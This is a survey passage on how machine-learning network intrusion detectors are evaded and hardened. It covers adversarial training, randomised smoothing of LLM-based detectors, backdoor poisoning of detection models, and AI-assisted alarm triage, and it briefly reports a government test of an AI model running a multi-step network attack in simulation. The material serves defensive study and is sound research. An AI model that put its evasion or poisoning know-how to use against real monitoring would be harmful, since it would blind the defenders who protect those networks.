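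Recent incident reports fit that view. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) reports on more than 750 cases investigated by Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident response team. In those cases, 65% of intruders got in through identity-based techniques, which cover phishing, stolen credentials, password guessing and insiders. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) describes attackers who increasingly "log in" with stolen passwords and tokens. The security company Sophos (2026) also found that identity-related methods were by far the most common way in, and that attackers had made few changes to their tools and tactics.

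Mandiant found that software exploits were the most common starting point, at 32% of intrusions. This is compatible with Unit 42's finding that most intrusions started with some misuse of identity, because Unit 42 combines several methods into one category and the two companies have different customers.

An intruder with a stolen password can evade a flow-based detector without having to search for traffic that it misses. If the intruder logs in to the payroll server with an accountant's password, the flow may have the same duration, packet sizes and timing as the accountant's own login. The defender then needs other information, such as whether the account has logged in from that machine before.

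Intruders can also blend in after they arrive. Mandiant reports that criminal and espionage groups keep abusing legitimate tools and built-in system functions to reduce the chance of detection. This resembles mimicry attacks on host-based detectors, except that the intruder need not calculate which actions will look normal. An intruder who gains administrator rights may also be able to switch off the detector on that machine, which is simpler than fooling it. Apruzzese and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis because a defence the attacker controls has already failed.

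These reports are limited as evidence about evasion because they cover only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, at organisations that called in one of these companies. The published figures describe how intruders got in, but not whether a learned detector was running or what score it gave the traffic. An intruder who padded packets to stay under a threshold might leave nothing that an investigator would recognise. Attackers may also change their methods if stolen passwords become less effective. For now, though, Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. An organisation that has not dealt with those would gain little from a more robust classifier.

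AI agents could make patient, adaptive attacks easier, but official tests have not yet shown how well they avoid detection. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated networks with no active defenders or defensive tools, and no penalty for actions that would raise an alarm. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that a newer version of the model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts. AISI cautioned that such results do not show how models would perform against defended company systems. According to The Decoder, the institute plans tests with active monitoring, incident responders and detection software on individual machines.

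## Making a single detector harder to fool

Altering an attack helps the attacker only if the detector classifies versions of the same harmful activity differently. A defender can remove the differences between versions before they reach the detector, train the detector on altered versions, prove that small changes cannot alter its classification, or run a second detector that checks for signs of tampering. These methods don't help against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and sends ordinary traffic.

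### Discarding what the attacker can change

Let R be the software that turns traffic into features, and let P be any change that the threat model permits. Altered traffic cannot affect the verdict if:

R(P(x)) = R(x) for every item x and every permitted change P

Any classifier that follows R then receives the same input for every version of an attack, so it classifies every version the same way, no matter how much the attacker knows or how long it searches. The same is true of benign traffic, so the attacker cannot use these changes to cause false alarms.

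A defender can easily violate this condition by accident. Suppose the attacker can delay packets, and the defender removes the gaps between packets from the features. The flow's duration and its number of bytes per second still reflect the delay. Even the packet count may change, because software that groups packets into flows usually closes a flow after a period of silence, so a long delay can split one flow into two. Rounding the gaps does not meet the condition either. If the software rounds them to the nearest tenth of a second, a delay of two milliseconds can move a gap from 0.149 to 0.151 seconds and change the rounded value from 0.1 to 0.2.

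Removing timing features also removes evidence. Suppose the ten daily attacks in the worked example are automated password attempts with perfectly regular gaps. Another 990 flows are harmless logins that differ from the attacks only in timing, because people type irregularly. All other traffic is easy to distinguish from these 1,000 flows. A detector that measures the gaps could separate the attacks from the harmless logins. Without the gaps, all 1,000 flows have the same features, and Mages and colleagues, following Gu and colleagues, call such flows "undistinguishable". The detector must then either flag all 1,000, with a precision of 1%, or miss every attack. The feature representation capability C_R, the upper limit on C_ID, falls from 1 to 0.55.

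An attacker who added random delays would have destroyed the timing evidence anyway. Removing timing from the detector's inputs makes it worse at catching careless intruders, but guarantees that careful ones can't evade it by changing their timing. When Hartl and colleagues retrained their network without timing and packet size, it lost only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. The loss is greater when an attacker can change more features, because the defender has to remove those too.

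*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) sorts the features of three datasets by how much control a remote attacker has over them. The attacker can set some directly, such as the sizes of its own packets, but can influence others only through sustained behaviour, such as the average gap between packets, which also depends on the server. The directly controllable group contains 14 of the 25 features in CIC-IDS-2018, 25 of 82 in HIKARI-2021 and 27 of 83 in RT-IoT2022. A detector that dropped this group would still use some features that the attacker could influence indirectly.

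Researchers also disagree about which features belong on the list. Li counts control flags as controllable, while Zaro treats them as fixed. Li also includes the destination port. An attacker can write any port number into a packet, but a password attempt on a file server works only if it reaches the port the server listens on.

### Rewriting ambiguous traffic

A defender can also remove ambiguities from the traffic itself. Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a traffic normaliser, a device between the internet and the protected network that rewrites packets which different machines might interpret differently. This removes the problem Ptacek and Newsham had described, in which a passive monitor cannot determine how the target will handle a packet.

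An attacker can send two contradictory versions of each of four characters, so that the target might read "root", "nice" or some mixture. A monitor that follows every possibility has 16 readings to check after four characters and more than a million after 20. The normaliser keeps the first version of each character and overwrites later ones that contradict it. In Handley and colleagues' example, both the monitor and the target then receive "noct".

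They looked for ambiguities by going through the headers of four internet protocols field by field. They found 73 possible normalisations, and their program performed 54 of them. They recommend applying a normalisation even when it stops no known attack, because it may block one they have overlooked. Many of the rules change only malformed packets and don't affect ordinary users, but others interfere with legitimate functions.

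| Normalisation | Ambiguity it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a packet's remaining hop count if it is low | The packet may expire between the monitor and the target | Breaks the diagnostic tool traceroute; packets in a routing loop may circulate forever |
| Clear the "don't fragment" flag | A router may drop the packet because it is too large for an internal link | Breaks the method by which senders find the best packet size |
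| Reassemble fragments | Overlapping fragments may contain different data | Takes memory, which an adversary can try to exhaust |
| Remove the window-scaling option | After a restart, the normaliser cannot tell which data the target will accept | Slows fast, long-distance connections |

On a PC that cost less than $1,000, the program normalised about 101,000 packets a second from a realistic recording. The same machine could copy about 727,000 packets a second without examining them. The test read packets from memory, so it left out the time needed to receive and send them. Handley and colleagues estimated that a version inside the operating system could keep up with a two-way link of 100 megabits per second. Networks and computers are both much faster now.

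The normaliser is also a new target. Unlike a passive monitor, it can block traffic when it runs out of memory, which protects the monitor but lets an adversary cut off legitimate users by filling that memory. Handley and colleagues reduce this risk by having a normaliser under attack start tracking a connection only after it has seen traffic from a machine inside the network. A flood of fragments still slowed their program, whose processing rate fell from 86 to 41 megabits per second as the fragments arrived further out of order.

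Some ambiguities remain because they depend on the application. TCP lets a sender mark one byte as urgent, and if an attacker marks the "b" in "robot", the receiving program reads either "robot" or "root", depending on its settings. This kind of normalisation also leaves packet timing unchanged and packet sizes mostly unchanged, so it would have done little against the attack on the four-part detector.

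### Training on altered attacks

Adversarial training keeps the features that an attacker can change but makes the detector rely on them less. Training normally adjusts a detector's settings θ to reduce its loss L, a number that grows as its answers get worse. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst permitted version of each item:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over x′ ∈ T(x) ]

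Here y is the true label of item x, and T(x) is the set of permitted versions of x. The inner maximum is an attack that searches T(x) for the version the current detector handles worst. The outer loop then adjusts the detector to classify that version correctly, and the attack starts again on the adjusted detector.

The small detector from the earlier example used the formula 0.1 + 0.6u + 0.2v (u for packet size, v for the gap) and a threshold of 0.8, so it caught an attack with u = 0.9 and v = 0.9. If the attacker can lower u by up to 0.1, the inner attack finds the version with u = 0.8, which scores 0.76 and gets through. The outer loop might then change the formula to 0.1 + 0.4u + 0.5v. The altered attack now scores 0.87 and raises an alarm.

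The new formula can also cause false alarms. A benign flow with u = 0.6 and v = 0.95 scored 0.65 before and now scores 0.815. This error is not inevitable, and training on more benign examples might prevent it. But the detector has to classify a larger region around each attack as malicious, so the false-alarm rate rises if benign traffic also occurs there.

Generating altered attacks once and adding them to the training data takes less computation, but the attack then never adapts to the improved detector. Alatawi used this method to train the ensemble that reduced evasion to 3%, so that result measures only how well the ensemble resisted alterations like those in its training data.

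Results for realistic alterations are weaker. In *Constraining Adversarial Attacks On Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024) required altered flows to obey rules about which features could change, which values they could take, how they depended on one another and how they were distributed. Adversarial training made most of the detectors more robust against unconstrained attacks but gave only "some resilience" against constrained ones.

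This is the opposite of what a defender needs, because unconstrained attacks often describe traffic that cannot exist. One possible reason is that an unconstrained inner attack spends much of its search on impossible flows, so the detector learns to resist changes it will never encounter.

Jin and Apostolaki (2025) report a better result in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*. Their method improved the robustness of network classifiers by 52.7% without reducing accuracy, and the gain extended to attackers not considered during training. This is evidence that adversarially trained classifiers can do more than memorise particular alterations. But if 52.7% is a relative improvement, the share of altered attacks detected could have risen from 40% to 61% or from 60% to 92%, so a defender would want to know the starting rate. False alarms can also rise sharply while accuracy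 stays the same.

Training only on altered attacks leaves the detector exposed to an adversary who shapes harmless traffic to raise alarms. To prevent this, the defender would also have to search for changes to benign flows that trigger alarms, and train the detector not to flag them. This conflicts with detecting altered attacks wherever the altered attacks and altered benign flows overlap. Adversarial training is also much slower than ordinary training, since a search with ten gradient steps makes each pass through the data take roughly ten times as long.

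### Proving that small changes cannot matter

Even if a detector survives every attack in a test, a better search might still find one that evades it. Zaro's exact solver could rule this out for tree-based detectors, but according to Li, exact verification has not scaled to models with billions of parameters. Randomised smoothing gives a weaker proof that works with any classifier.

The method adds random noise to an item's features many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common verdict. If the attacker moves the item slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The old and new clouds still overlap heavily, so a large majority cannot disappear at once. When a share p_A of the noisy copies receives the winning verdict, no change with an ℓ2 distance below the following radius can alter the result:

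r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.25 and 84% of the copies agree, the certified radius is about 0.25. If 97.7% agree, it is about 0.5.

The software estimates p_A from a limited number of copies, so it uses a cautious lower bound. If that bound is not above one half, the smoothed detector abstains. The guarantee covers every search method, known or unknown, but only for changes within the radius. It does not ensure that the verdict is correct, since a missed attack can also have a large certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of items that the detector classifies correctly with at least a given radius.

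This is harder for network traffic because its features differ so much in kind. *BARS*, a 2023 certification method that shares only its name with the feature-selection method mentioned earlier, addressed this by fitting the noise to the detector's decision boundary. But an attacker may pad packets, delay them and insert dummy packets all at once. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out the general problem that certificates for one type of input are insufficient when an adversary changes continuous and discrete inputs together.

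In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed their noise around padding, delays and dummy packets, so that one certificate covers all three. They tested six traffic classifiers on two datasets against three systems that generate altered flows. They report much stronger guarantees than those of BARS and two other methods, with "very minimal" losses on unaltered traffic.

Yan and colleagues also combined the certified classifiers with anomaly detectors to counter both small and large alterations. A small alteration stays within the certified region, while a large one may make the flow look abnormal. They report consistently high success for this combination across attack strengths. On another network, the result would depend on whether the anomaly detector could catch large alterations without too many false alarms. Zaro's two simple anomaly detectors caught few new attacks even at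 a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### When the radius does not match the attacker's budget

In a 2026 preprint, Li smoothed a detector that writes a flow's features out as text and has a large language model classify the flow. Earlier attacks that changed only the features an attacker can directly control had fooled such detectors more than 60% of the time on several datasets. Li added noise only to those features, fine-tuned two models (LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B) on noisy copies of the training data, and certified between 120 and 168 test flows per dataset.

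The assumed attacker could change every controllable feature by up to 0.05 on a normalised scale. This ℓ∞ budget limits each feature separately, but the certificate uses ℓ2 distance, which combines the changes to all features. If 14 features each change by 0.05, the ℓ2 distance is 0.05 × √14, or about 0.19, so a certified radius of 0.05 would be far too small. The table shows the radius needed for full protection and the share of flows that each model classified correctly with a certified radius at least that large.

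| Dataset | Controllable features | Radius needed | LLaMA3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 14 | 0.19 | 69.4% | 55.0% |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 | 0.25 | 65.0% | 100% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 | 0.26 | 3.0% | 3.6% |

The method worked perfectly in one case and failed almost completely in two. On RT-IoT2022, the models' predictions were unstable on noisy flows. When Li increased the number of noisy training copies per flow from two to four, certified accuracy rose to 76% and 69%. On the other datasets, training on noisy copies raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 from between 14% and 57% to between 68% and 100%.

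Restricting the noise to controllable features helped less than it first seemed to. On CIC-IDS-2018, LLaMA3-8B reached a certified accuracy of 76% with restricted noise and 4% with noise on all features, but Li had trained the model only on restricted noise. When separate models were each trained and tested on the same kind of noise, the advantage of restricted noise shrank to 4–19 percentage points.

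Li's attack model also has budgets of 0.15 and 0.30. With 14 features, certifying a flow against a budget of 0.15 requires a radius of about 0.56. At the noise level in the table, Li's procedure can certify a radius of at most about 0.46, even if all 200 noisy copies agree, so it could not certify any flow against this attacker. More noise allows larger radii but makes classification harder. With four times as much noise, LLaMA3-8B's median radius on CIC-IDS-2018 rose from 0.46 to 0.96, while its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 fell from 76% to 67%.

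Converting between distances does not show how much bandwidth or time a radius represents. The same radius can give different flows very different protection against the same attacker. Suppose a feature counts bytes in millions, and the attacker may use 25% more bandwidth. The password attempt of 20,000 bytes can then change by 0.005, so a radius of 0.05 covers ten times what the attacker can do. A flow of 800,000 bytes can change by 0.2, so the same radius covers only a quarter of what the attacker can do.

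A control flag is either 0 or 1, so changing it moves the item by a distance of 1. Li notes that the radii used for the main results are too small to include such a change, and treats the certificate as conservative for that reason. Those certificates therefore offer no protection if the attacker sets or clears a flag, although Li lists flags among the features that the attacker controls.

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly on unaltered flows from CIC-IDS-2018, from about 84% for the LLaMA3-8B detector before noise training to 82% for the smoothed version. But it greatly increases the computing required, because each flow needs 220 runs of the language model. Li's timings suggest that certifying a million flows a day would occupy roughly a hundred high-end graphics processors or more.

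The smoothed detector also abstained on 8% of these flows. If the operator treats abstentions as alarms, abstaining on 1% of benign traffic would add 10,000 false alarms a day in the worked example. If the operator ignores them, an attacker can evade detection by making the detector abstain. Li's sample is too small to estimate the effect on precision because it includes only 40 benign flows from each dataset. One false alarm among 40 flows is a rate of 2.5%, which would mean 25,000 false alarms a day in the worked example.

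### Looking for traces of tampering

Some defenders leave the main detector unchanged and add another that tries to recognise altered inputs. Debicha (2023) found that this efficiently reduces the effect of evasion attacks but makes the system more complex (*Protecting network intrusion detection systems from evasion attacks*). The combined system usually raises an alarm when either detector does (an OR rule), so the added detector's false alarms come on top of the existing ones.

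In *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (July 2026), Bunzel and Siwakoti tested two such detectors on traffic from household devices like cameras and smart speakers. They wanted to protect an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Because the autoencoder learns only from benign traffic, it should reconstruct attacks less accurately, and a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

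The attack used PANDA, a method Swain and colleagues published in 2024. PANDA writes each packet as 235 bits and stacks 235 packets into a square black-and-white image. It then takes one step along the gradient, changing only the 32 bits in each row that encode the time since the previous packet. In principle, the attacker can turn the altered image back into packets.

The Residual Localisation Detector (RLD) uses the fact that this attack changes only timing. It divides the reconstruction error in the timing columns by the error in the whole image and raises an alarm if the result is at least 0.16. The second detector, Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency (FPC), uses a small autoencoder trained on the timing bits of unaltered traffic and flags sequences that the autoencoder reconstructs poorly.

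Half of the test sequences were altered, so the last column of the table recalculates precision for one altered sequence in 100,000.

| Detector | Altered sequences caught | False alarms on unaltered sequences | Precision in the test | Precision at one in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLD | 38,947 of 39,058 | 2 of 39,058 | 99.99% | 16% |
| FPC | 1,323 of 1,342 | 1 of 1,342 | 99.9% | 1.3% |

A precision of 16% would be good at this base rate, but both recalculated figures depend on one or two false alarms and could be several times too high or too low. The main detector would raise far more false alarms because its threshold was the 95th percentile of errors on benign training data. That implies a false-alarm rate of about 5%, or 50,000 per million benign sequences.

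Despite its high average detection rate, RLD caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans on one device, a smart light bulb. RLD missed only 111 of the 39,058 altered sequences overall, so at most about 150 of the sequences can have come from these two cases. A network with many such bulbs would have a much lower overall detection rate.

A more basic problem appeared when Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered images as real packets. Packet times must be whole microseconds and move forward, and correcting them partly undid the changes. The reconstruction error returned almost to its original value, so the main detector could recognise the attacks again. The size of the gradient step may be another reason, because each bit in the image starts as 0 or 1, and a step of 0.5 either leaves it unchanged or moves it to 0.5, which no packet can contain.

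RLD was tested on the images before this conversion, so its results are for attacks that nobody could send. FPC was tested more realistically, on the converted packets, but those attacks had lost most of their ability to evade the main detector. So neither detector was tested on altered traffic that an attacker could both send and get past the main detector.

Bunzel and Siwakoti also assumed an attacker who did not know about the added detectors, and left adaptive attacks for future work. They acknowledged that an attacker could keep the timing close to normal and alter other fields. Both detectors use only timing because the researchers knew that PANDA changes nothing else, but a defender will seldom know in advance what an attack will change.

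### Testing a defence against someone who knows about it

*MMCert* (2024), a paper on models that combine several kinds of input, cites earlier studies in which strong adaptive attacks broke most defences that lack a proof. A useful test therefore lets the attacker search against the complete, defended system. To test RLD, the attacker would reduce both the main detector's error and the timing columns' share of that error in the same search, much as He and colleagues fooled three detectors of altered images at once. A test of adversarial training needs search methods that were not used in the training. A test of a smoothed detector should include changes beyond its certified radius and attempts to make it abstain. Testers of a normaliser should look for ambiguities it leaves in place and try to exhaust its memory.

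The altered attacks also have to be real network traffic. An experimenter can send them across a network, record the packets where the detector would sit, recalculate the features from the packets and check that the attacks still do their harm. The experimenter should also run the undefended detector on the same recordings. If it catches the altered attacks too, as PANDA's main detector probably would have done after the conversion to packets, catching them is not evidence that the new defence helps.

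Measuring precision at a realistic base rate takes a lot of benign traffic. In the worked example, about half the alarms are real when the false-alarm rate is 0.001%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that, a tester would need to see no false alarms in about 300,000 independent benign flows, or in more if many of the flows come from the same few programs. The tester should also measure false alarms on harmless flows that an adversary has shaped, because a defence can catch more altered attacks simply by raising alarms on a wider range of traffic.

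## Changing the system around the detectors

Every way of hardening a single detector still lets some attacks through. A defender can instead plan for detectors to fail sometimes, by changing how the organisation combines them, updates them and acts on their alarms, or by limiting the harm an undetected intruder can do.

### Rules that change during an attack

The fixed rule in the four-part system still ignored the false-alarm filter, C4, after the attacker had learned to evade the recurrent network, C3. Mages and colleagues suggest adjusting such a rule during operation, but to do this the defender would have to know how often each combination of outputs now occurs in attacks and in benign traffic.

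Analysts cannot learn this from alarms alone, because the useful evidence was in flows that C4 flagged and the rule suppressed. On the network in the worked example, the published error rates imply that the rule would suppress about 60 such benign flows a day. It would also suppress at most one attack every two or three days on unaltered traffic, but at least six a day once the attacker altered its attacks. An analyst who checked ten suppressed flows a day would then find about one attack a day, instead of at most one a fortnight, and would see within days that the rule needed changing.

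An adversary can also use the feedback to manipulate the rule. Suppose the defender now lets C4 raise alarms alone. C4 flags 98% of altered attacks and 0.007% of benign flows, so it is about 14,000 times as likely to flag an altered attack as a benign flow. If the adversary sends 10,000 harmless flows a day that trigger C4, this ratio falls to about 97. If a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, C4 alone justifies an alarm only when the ratio exceeds about 100, so the updated rule would no longer let C4 raise alarms alone. The adversary could then stop sending decoys and go back to evading C3. This would work even if the analysts had labelled every decoy correctly.

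As with self-adjusting thresholds, slower updates make the system harder for an attacker to steer but delay necessary changes. A defender could instead choose a fixed configuration for its performance under attack, though Mages and colleagues note that this may reduce performance in normal operation. For example, C4 alone had a lower C_ID than the full system on unaltered traffic but a higher one under attack. Its false alarms would still have overwhelmed analysts once the attacker altered benign traffic too.

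Disagreement between detectors can replace some of the feedback from analysts. *Self-adaptive web intrusion detection system* (2009) describes four detectors that examined partly overlapping aspects of web requests. When the detectors disagreed, the system adapted some of their models. It discovered new kinds of intrusion, but the number of attacks it correctly detected slowly decreased.

### Reweighting detectors by type of attack

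*AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) changes the weights of six classifiers for each flow. It calculates a suspicion score from the uncertainty of the combined prediction, the disagreement among the classifiers, and the flow's distance from normal benign traffic. If that distance is above a threshold, the system treats the flow as one whose features someone has shifted by adding noise or a constant offset. Otherwise, it treats the flow as a gradient attack.

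The system then gives more weight to the classifiers that did best on the suspected type of attack. Each classifier's weight is proportional to the cube of its accuracy, so one with 90% accuracy counts about 3.4 times as much as one with 60%. About three-quarters of the samples skip these steps because the classifiers agree and are confident.

The table compares AMDS with an ordinary vote and with a set of classifiers that had adversarial training. The figures are accuracies on CSE-CIC-IDS2018.

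| Test data | Ordinary vote | Adversarial training | AMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.3% | 99.3% | 96.3% |
| Five gradient attacks, average | 92.5% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Random noise | 54.5% | 53.4% | 83.8% |
| Constant offset | 49.1% | 48.9% | 55.2% |
| All seven attacks, average | 80.9% | 80.3% | 84.8% |

The overall gain depends on the random-noise test. Without it, AMDS would average 85.0% and the ordinary vote 85.3%. Random noise is also a poor model of an adversary, who would choose changes that help the attack. On a second dataset, UNSW-NB15, accuracy was 52.7% with AMDS and 52.9% without it.

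AMDS also made more mistakes on unaltered data. If those samples were all benign, as the description of the test set suggests, its 3.7% error rate would produce 37,000 false alarms a day in the worked example.

Olukola and Rahimi tested two adaptive attacks in which the attacker had full knowledge of the system and tried to lower the suspicion score while still causing a wrong classification. The stronger attack succeeded 4.2% of the time. But neither attack lowered the score, and the ordinary vote was more accurate than AMDS against the stronger one (95.8% versus 94.4%). Because that attack barely affected the undefended classifiers, the test provides little evidence that the defence works.

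The suspicion score did not do well in this test either. It flagged between 1.8% and 14% of altered samples, depending on the attack, although its threshold was meant to flag 10% of unaltered ones.

The weights for each type of attack stay fixed during operation. Olukola and Rahimi suggest updating them, but warn that the system would have to distinguish real changes in attacks from attempts to manipulate its learning. Even with fixed weights, an attacker who could move a flow across the distance threshold might make the system choose the wrong set of weights.

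Research on such defences is recent. *SAGE* (2025), which chooses a defence for each sample, reports no known earlier work on dynamic defences for learned intrusion detectors under adversarial attack.

### Retraining and poisoned data

Retraining makes an attacker's knowledge outdated, as the experiment with daily retraining showed. The advantage may shrink if the attacker retrains too. In *NetGuise* (2026), which studies evasion of censors' traffic classifiers, the censor recovered less with each round of retraining.

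Retraining also lets an adversary influence the detector through its data. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a neural network trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. A backdoor makes the detector misclassify flows that contain a particular pattern, called a trigger, while it handles other traffic normally. Changing 0.001% of the training data, or ten flows in a million, was enough. Triggers based on timing needed the least poisoned data. Accuracy on clean traffic hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

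The attacker in this experiment could change training data but had no access to the model. An outsider would find poisoning the data harder, because the poisoned flows also need the wrong label. However, if an organisation labels all traffic as benign unless an alarm is confirmed, it gives that label to every attack it misses.

Spelter and colleagues looked for backdoors by changing one feature at a time and measuring how often the model then classified attack flows as benign. This was not enough, because clean models are also sensitive to some features. When the trigger was the rate of packets returning from the server, that feature ranked only 21st. They then compared the suspect model with one trained on a small, trusted dataset and ranked features by the difference between the two models, which put the packet rate first. For another trigger, based on the total gap between returning packets,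 the correct feature ranked second, behind an unpoisoned feature.

Once defenders know the trigger, they can remove matching training samples and retrain, or disable the parts of the neural network that respond to it. Either way, they first need some data that the adversary has not touched. Such data may be hard to guarantee if an intruder has been in the monitored network for months.

Poison can also persist when a detector learns in stages. Ariffin et al. (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, stored some earlier flows and mixed them with each new batch of training data. Without the stored flows, accuracy fell to 0.5% after four stages. Storing 1% of each class kept it at 99.5%. The test exaggerates the problem because benign traffic appeared only in the first stage, but a detector that learns this way still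 needs to store some earlier traffic. An attacker who corrupts that stored traffic can affect every later update. Ariffin et al. assume the attacker can write to the stored data, which would usually require breaking into the training system or the labelling process.

Anomaly detectors face a similar risk even without labels. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) cites work by Rubinstein and colleagues in which poisoned data shifted a detector's model of normal activity. NIST had warned in its guide of the same danger for profiles that keep adjusting.

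*Online AutoML* (2026) reports more encouraging results from adversarial training on models that update continuously. At the highest poisoning rate, the best models still had an F1 score of 0.904 when the attacker changed labels and 0.933 when it added noise. F1 combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1. Both attacks are meant to lower the model's overall performance. A high F1 score does not rule out a backdoor, which leaves overall performance intact.

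### Choosing a detector at random

A defender can also make it harder to predict which detector will examine a flow. Suppose there are three detectors, and the attacker can evade any two but not all three. If the system picks one at random for each flow, an attack flow has a two-thirds chance of getting through, and an intrusion that needs ten such flows has a 1.7% chance of avoiding every alarm. If the system instead picks one detector at random each day, and all ten flows fall on the same day, the chance is 67%.

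A system that runs all three detectors and raises an alarm whenever any of them does would catch all of these flows. But if each detector raises 1,000 false alarms a day, that system could raise up to 3,000, while random choice would still raise about 1,000. Random choice makes sense when the defender cannot handle the extra alarms or computing. It does not protect against a change that evades all three detectors.

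Most of the evidence for such defences comes from other fields. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) replaces a single detector of false measurements with a changing pool of models and combines their decisions. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026), also about power grids, varies the defence itself. Choosing among the available defences at random slowed the attacker's learning. Detection still fell as the attacker collected more measurements, but it stayed substantially higher than when the defender always chose the highest-rated defence.

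Detection thresholds can also vary. In simulations, *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) found that planned changes to the threshold over time balanced false alarms and detection delay better than a fixed threshold did, especially when the damage from an attack varied with time. It left random thresholds for future work.

### Judging whole campaigns

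An intruder usually has to do several things, such as stealing a password, moving to another machine and copying data. The defender may need to notice only one of them. If an intrusion has ten steps, and each has an independent 20% chance of raising an alarm, the probability of at least one alarm is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Requiring several alarms about the same sequence of events lowers this probability but removes far more false alarms. The table assumes that each harmless event has an independent 0.1% chance of raising an alarm.

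| Alarms required in ten events | Intrusions detected | Harmless sequences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 89% | 1.0% |
| At least two | 62% | 0.0045% |
| At least three | 32% | 0.00001% |

An adaptive adversary breaks the assumption that each step of an intrusion is detected independently. The steps may share a stolen account, a tool or a way of disguising traffic, so a method that hides one step may hide them all. Suppose four-fifths of intruders have a disguise that hides every step, and the rest are detected at every step. The average detection rate per step is still 20%, but the chance of detecting a ten-step intrusion is 20% instead of the 89% expected if the steps were independent. An adversary can also choose steps that are harder to detect. If that lowers the detection rate to 2% per step, the chance of any alarm over ten steps is 18%, even when the steps are independent.

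Analysts' workload has the same effect. If each of the ten steps raises an alarm 20% of the time but analysts open only one alarm in ten, they again have an 18% chance of opening at least one alarm about the intrusion. An alarm at the tenth step may also come too late to prevent the damage.

Provenance graphs suit this kind of detection because they link the events on a machine. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang et al., 2026) tested five provenance-based detectors on data from two commercial security services covering about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. The tests used two real attacks. In one, intruders took over cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. In the other, an intruder had been stealing information since before anyone installed a detector. Nodlink classifies processes, while the other four detectors classify all the nodes in the graph, including files and network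 connections.

| Detector | Mining: detection rate | Mining: false-alarm rate | Theft: detection rate | Theft: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodlink | 86.2% | 18.5% | 95.0% | 12.7% |
| Magic | 39.5% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 34.8% |
| Kairos | 1.6% | 52.4% | 12.5% | 25.7% |
| Flash | 0.4% | 4.3% | 25.0% | 29.6% |
| Orthrus | 0.03% | 0.004% | 0% | 0.08% |

Magic, Kairos and Flash flagged a larger share of benign nodes than of malicious ones in both attacks. Nodlink did much better, partly because the miners encoded their commands in a way that was rare on that machine. It also detected the information theft, even though its training data contained some of the intruder's activity. That activity was rare enough to still look unusual, so this accidental contamination did less harm than deliberate poisoning might.

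Grouping repeated alerts can make a detector's output more manageable. In the mining attack, Nodlink flagged about 67,000 nodes, of which nearly 40,000 were benign. Many were repeated runs of the same programs. Grouping them left 433 distinct items, which a team could plausibly check, and about a quarter of those (112) belonged to the attack.

Orthrus has a very low detection rate per node, but on average it raised only nine true and nine false alarms about the mining attack. One true alarm could have been enough to start an investigation. In a separate count, however, it raised six false alarms and no true ones, so a team could not depend on it.

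The field data also show that these detectors are hard to maintain. On a machine whose users did something new every day, Magic, Flash and Nodlink had false-alarm rates above 23% without any attack. An organisation also cannot simply train one detector and install it everywhere. In tests with simulated attacks, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which summarises performance over all thresholds, fell by an average of 27% when the training data came from a different machine and 38% when it came from a different operating system.

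All the data came from one organisation. The real intruders used several methods to hide, but Xiao and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to these detectors. Such attackers could presumably avoid the unusual commands that revealed the miners.

### Automated alarm triage

Software can also sort alarms before an analyst opens them. Xiao and colleagues grouped processes with similar behaviour and treated groups of more than 20 processes as false alarms. This reduced Nodlink's false-alarm rate on the changing machine from about 25% to about 10%. Analysts could instead check one process from each group, which would cut their work by about two-thirds.

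They give no figure for how many real attacks the first method would dismiss. The mining attack ran the same programs many times, so its processes might well have formed large groups. An adversary who knows the limit of 20 could repeat an action until the software treats it as routine. Checking one process per group is safer, since the analyst still sees an example of each kind of behaviour.

Language models can help with alarms that need interpretation. Xiao and colleagues gave a language model an encoded command from the mining attack. It decoded the command, recognised a known mining script and extracted the address of the attacker's server. This could save an analyst time, but a single example does not establish an error rate.

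A triage system that can close alarms acts as another false-alarm filter. If it closes 90% of false alarms and 5% of real ones, the worked example's 1,010 or so alarms a day would fall to about 110, nine of them real. A team that checks 100 alarms a day would then find eight or nine attacks instead of one.

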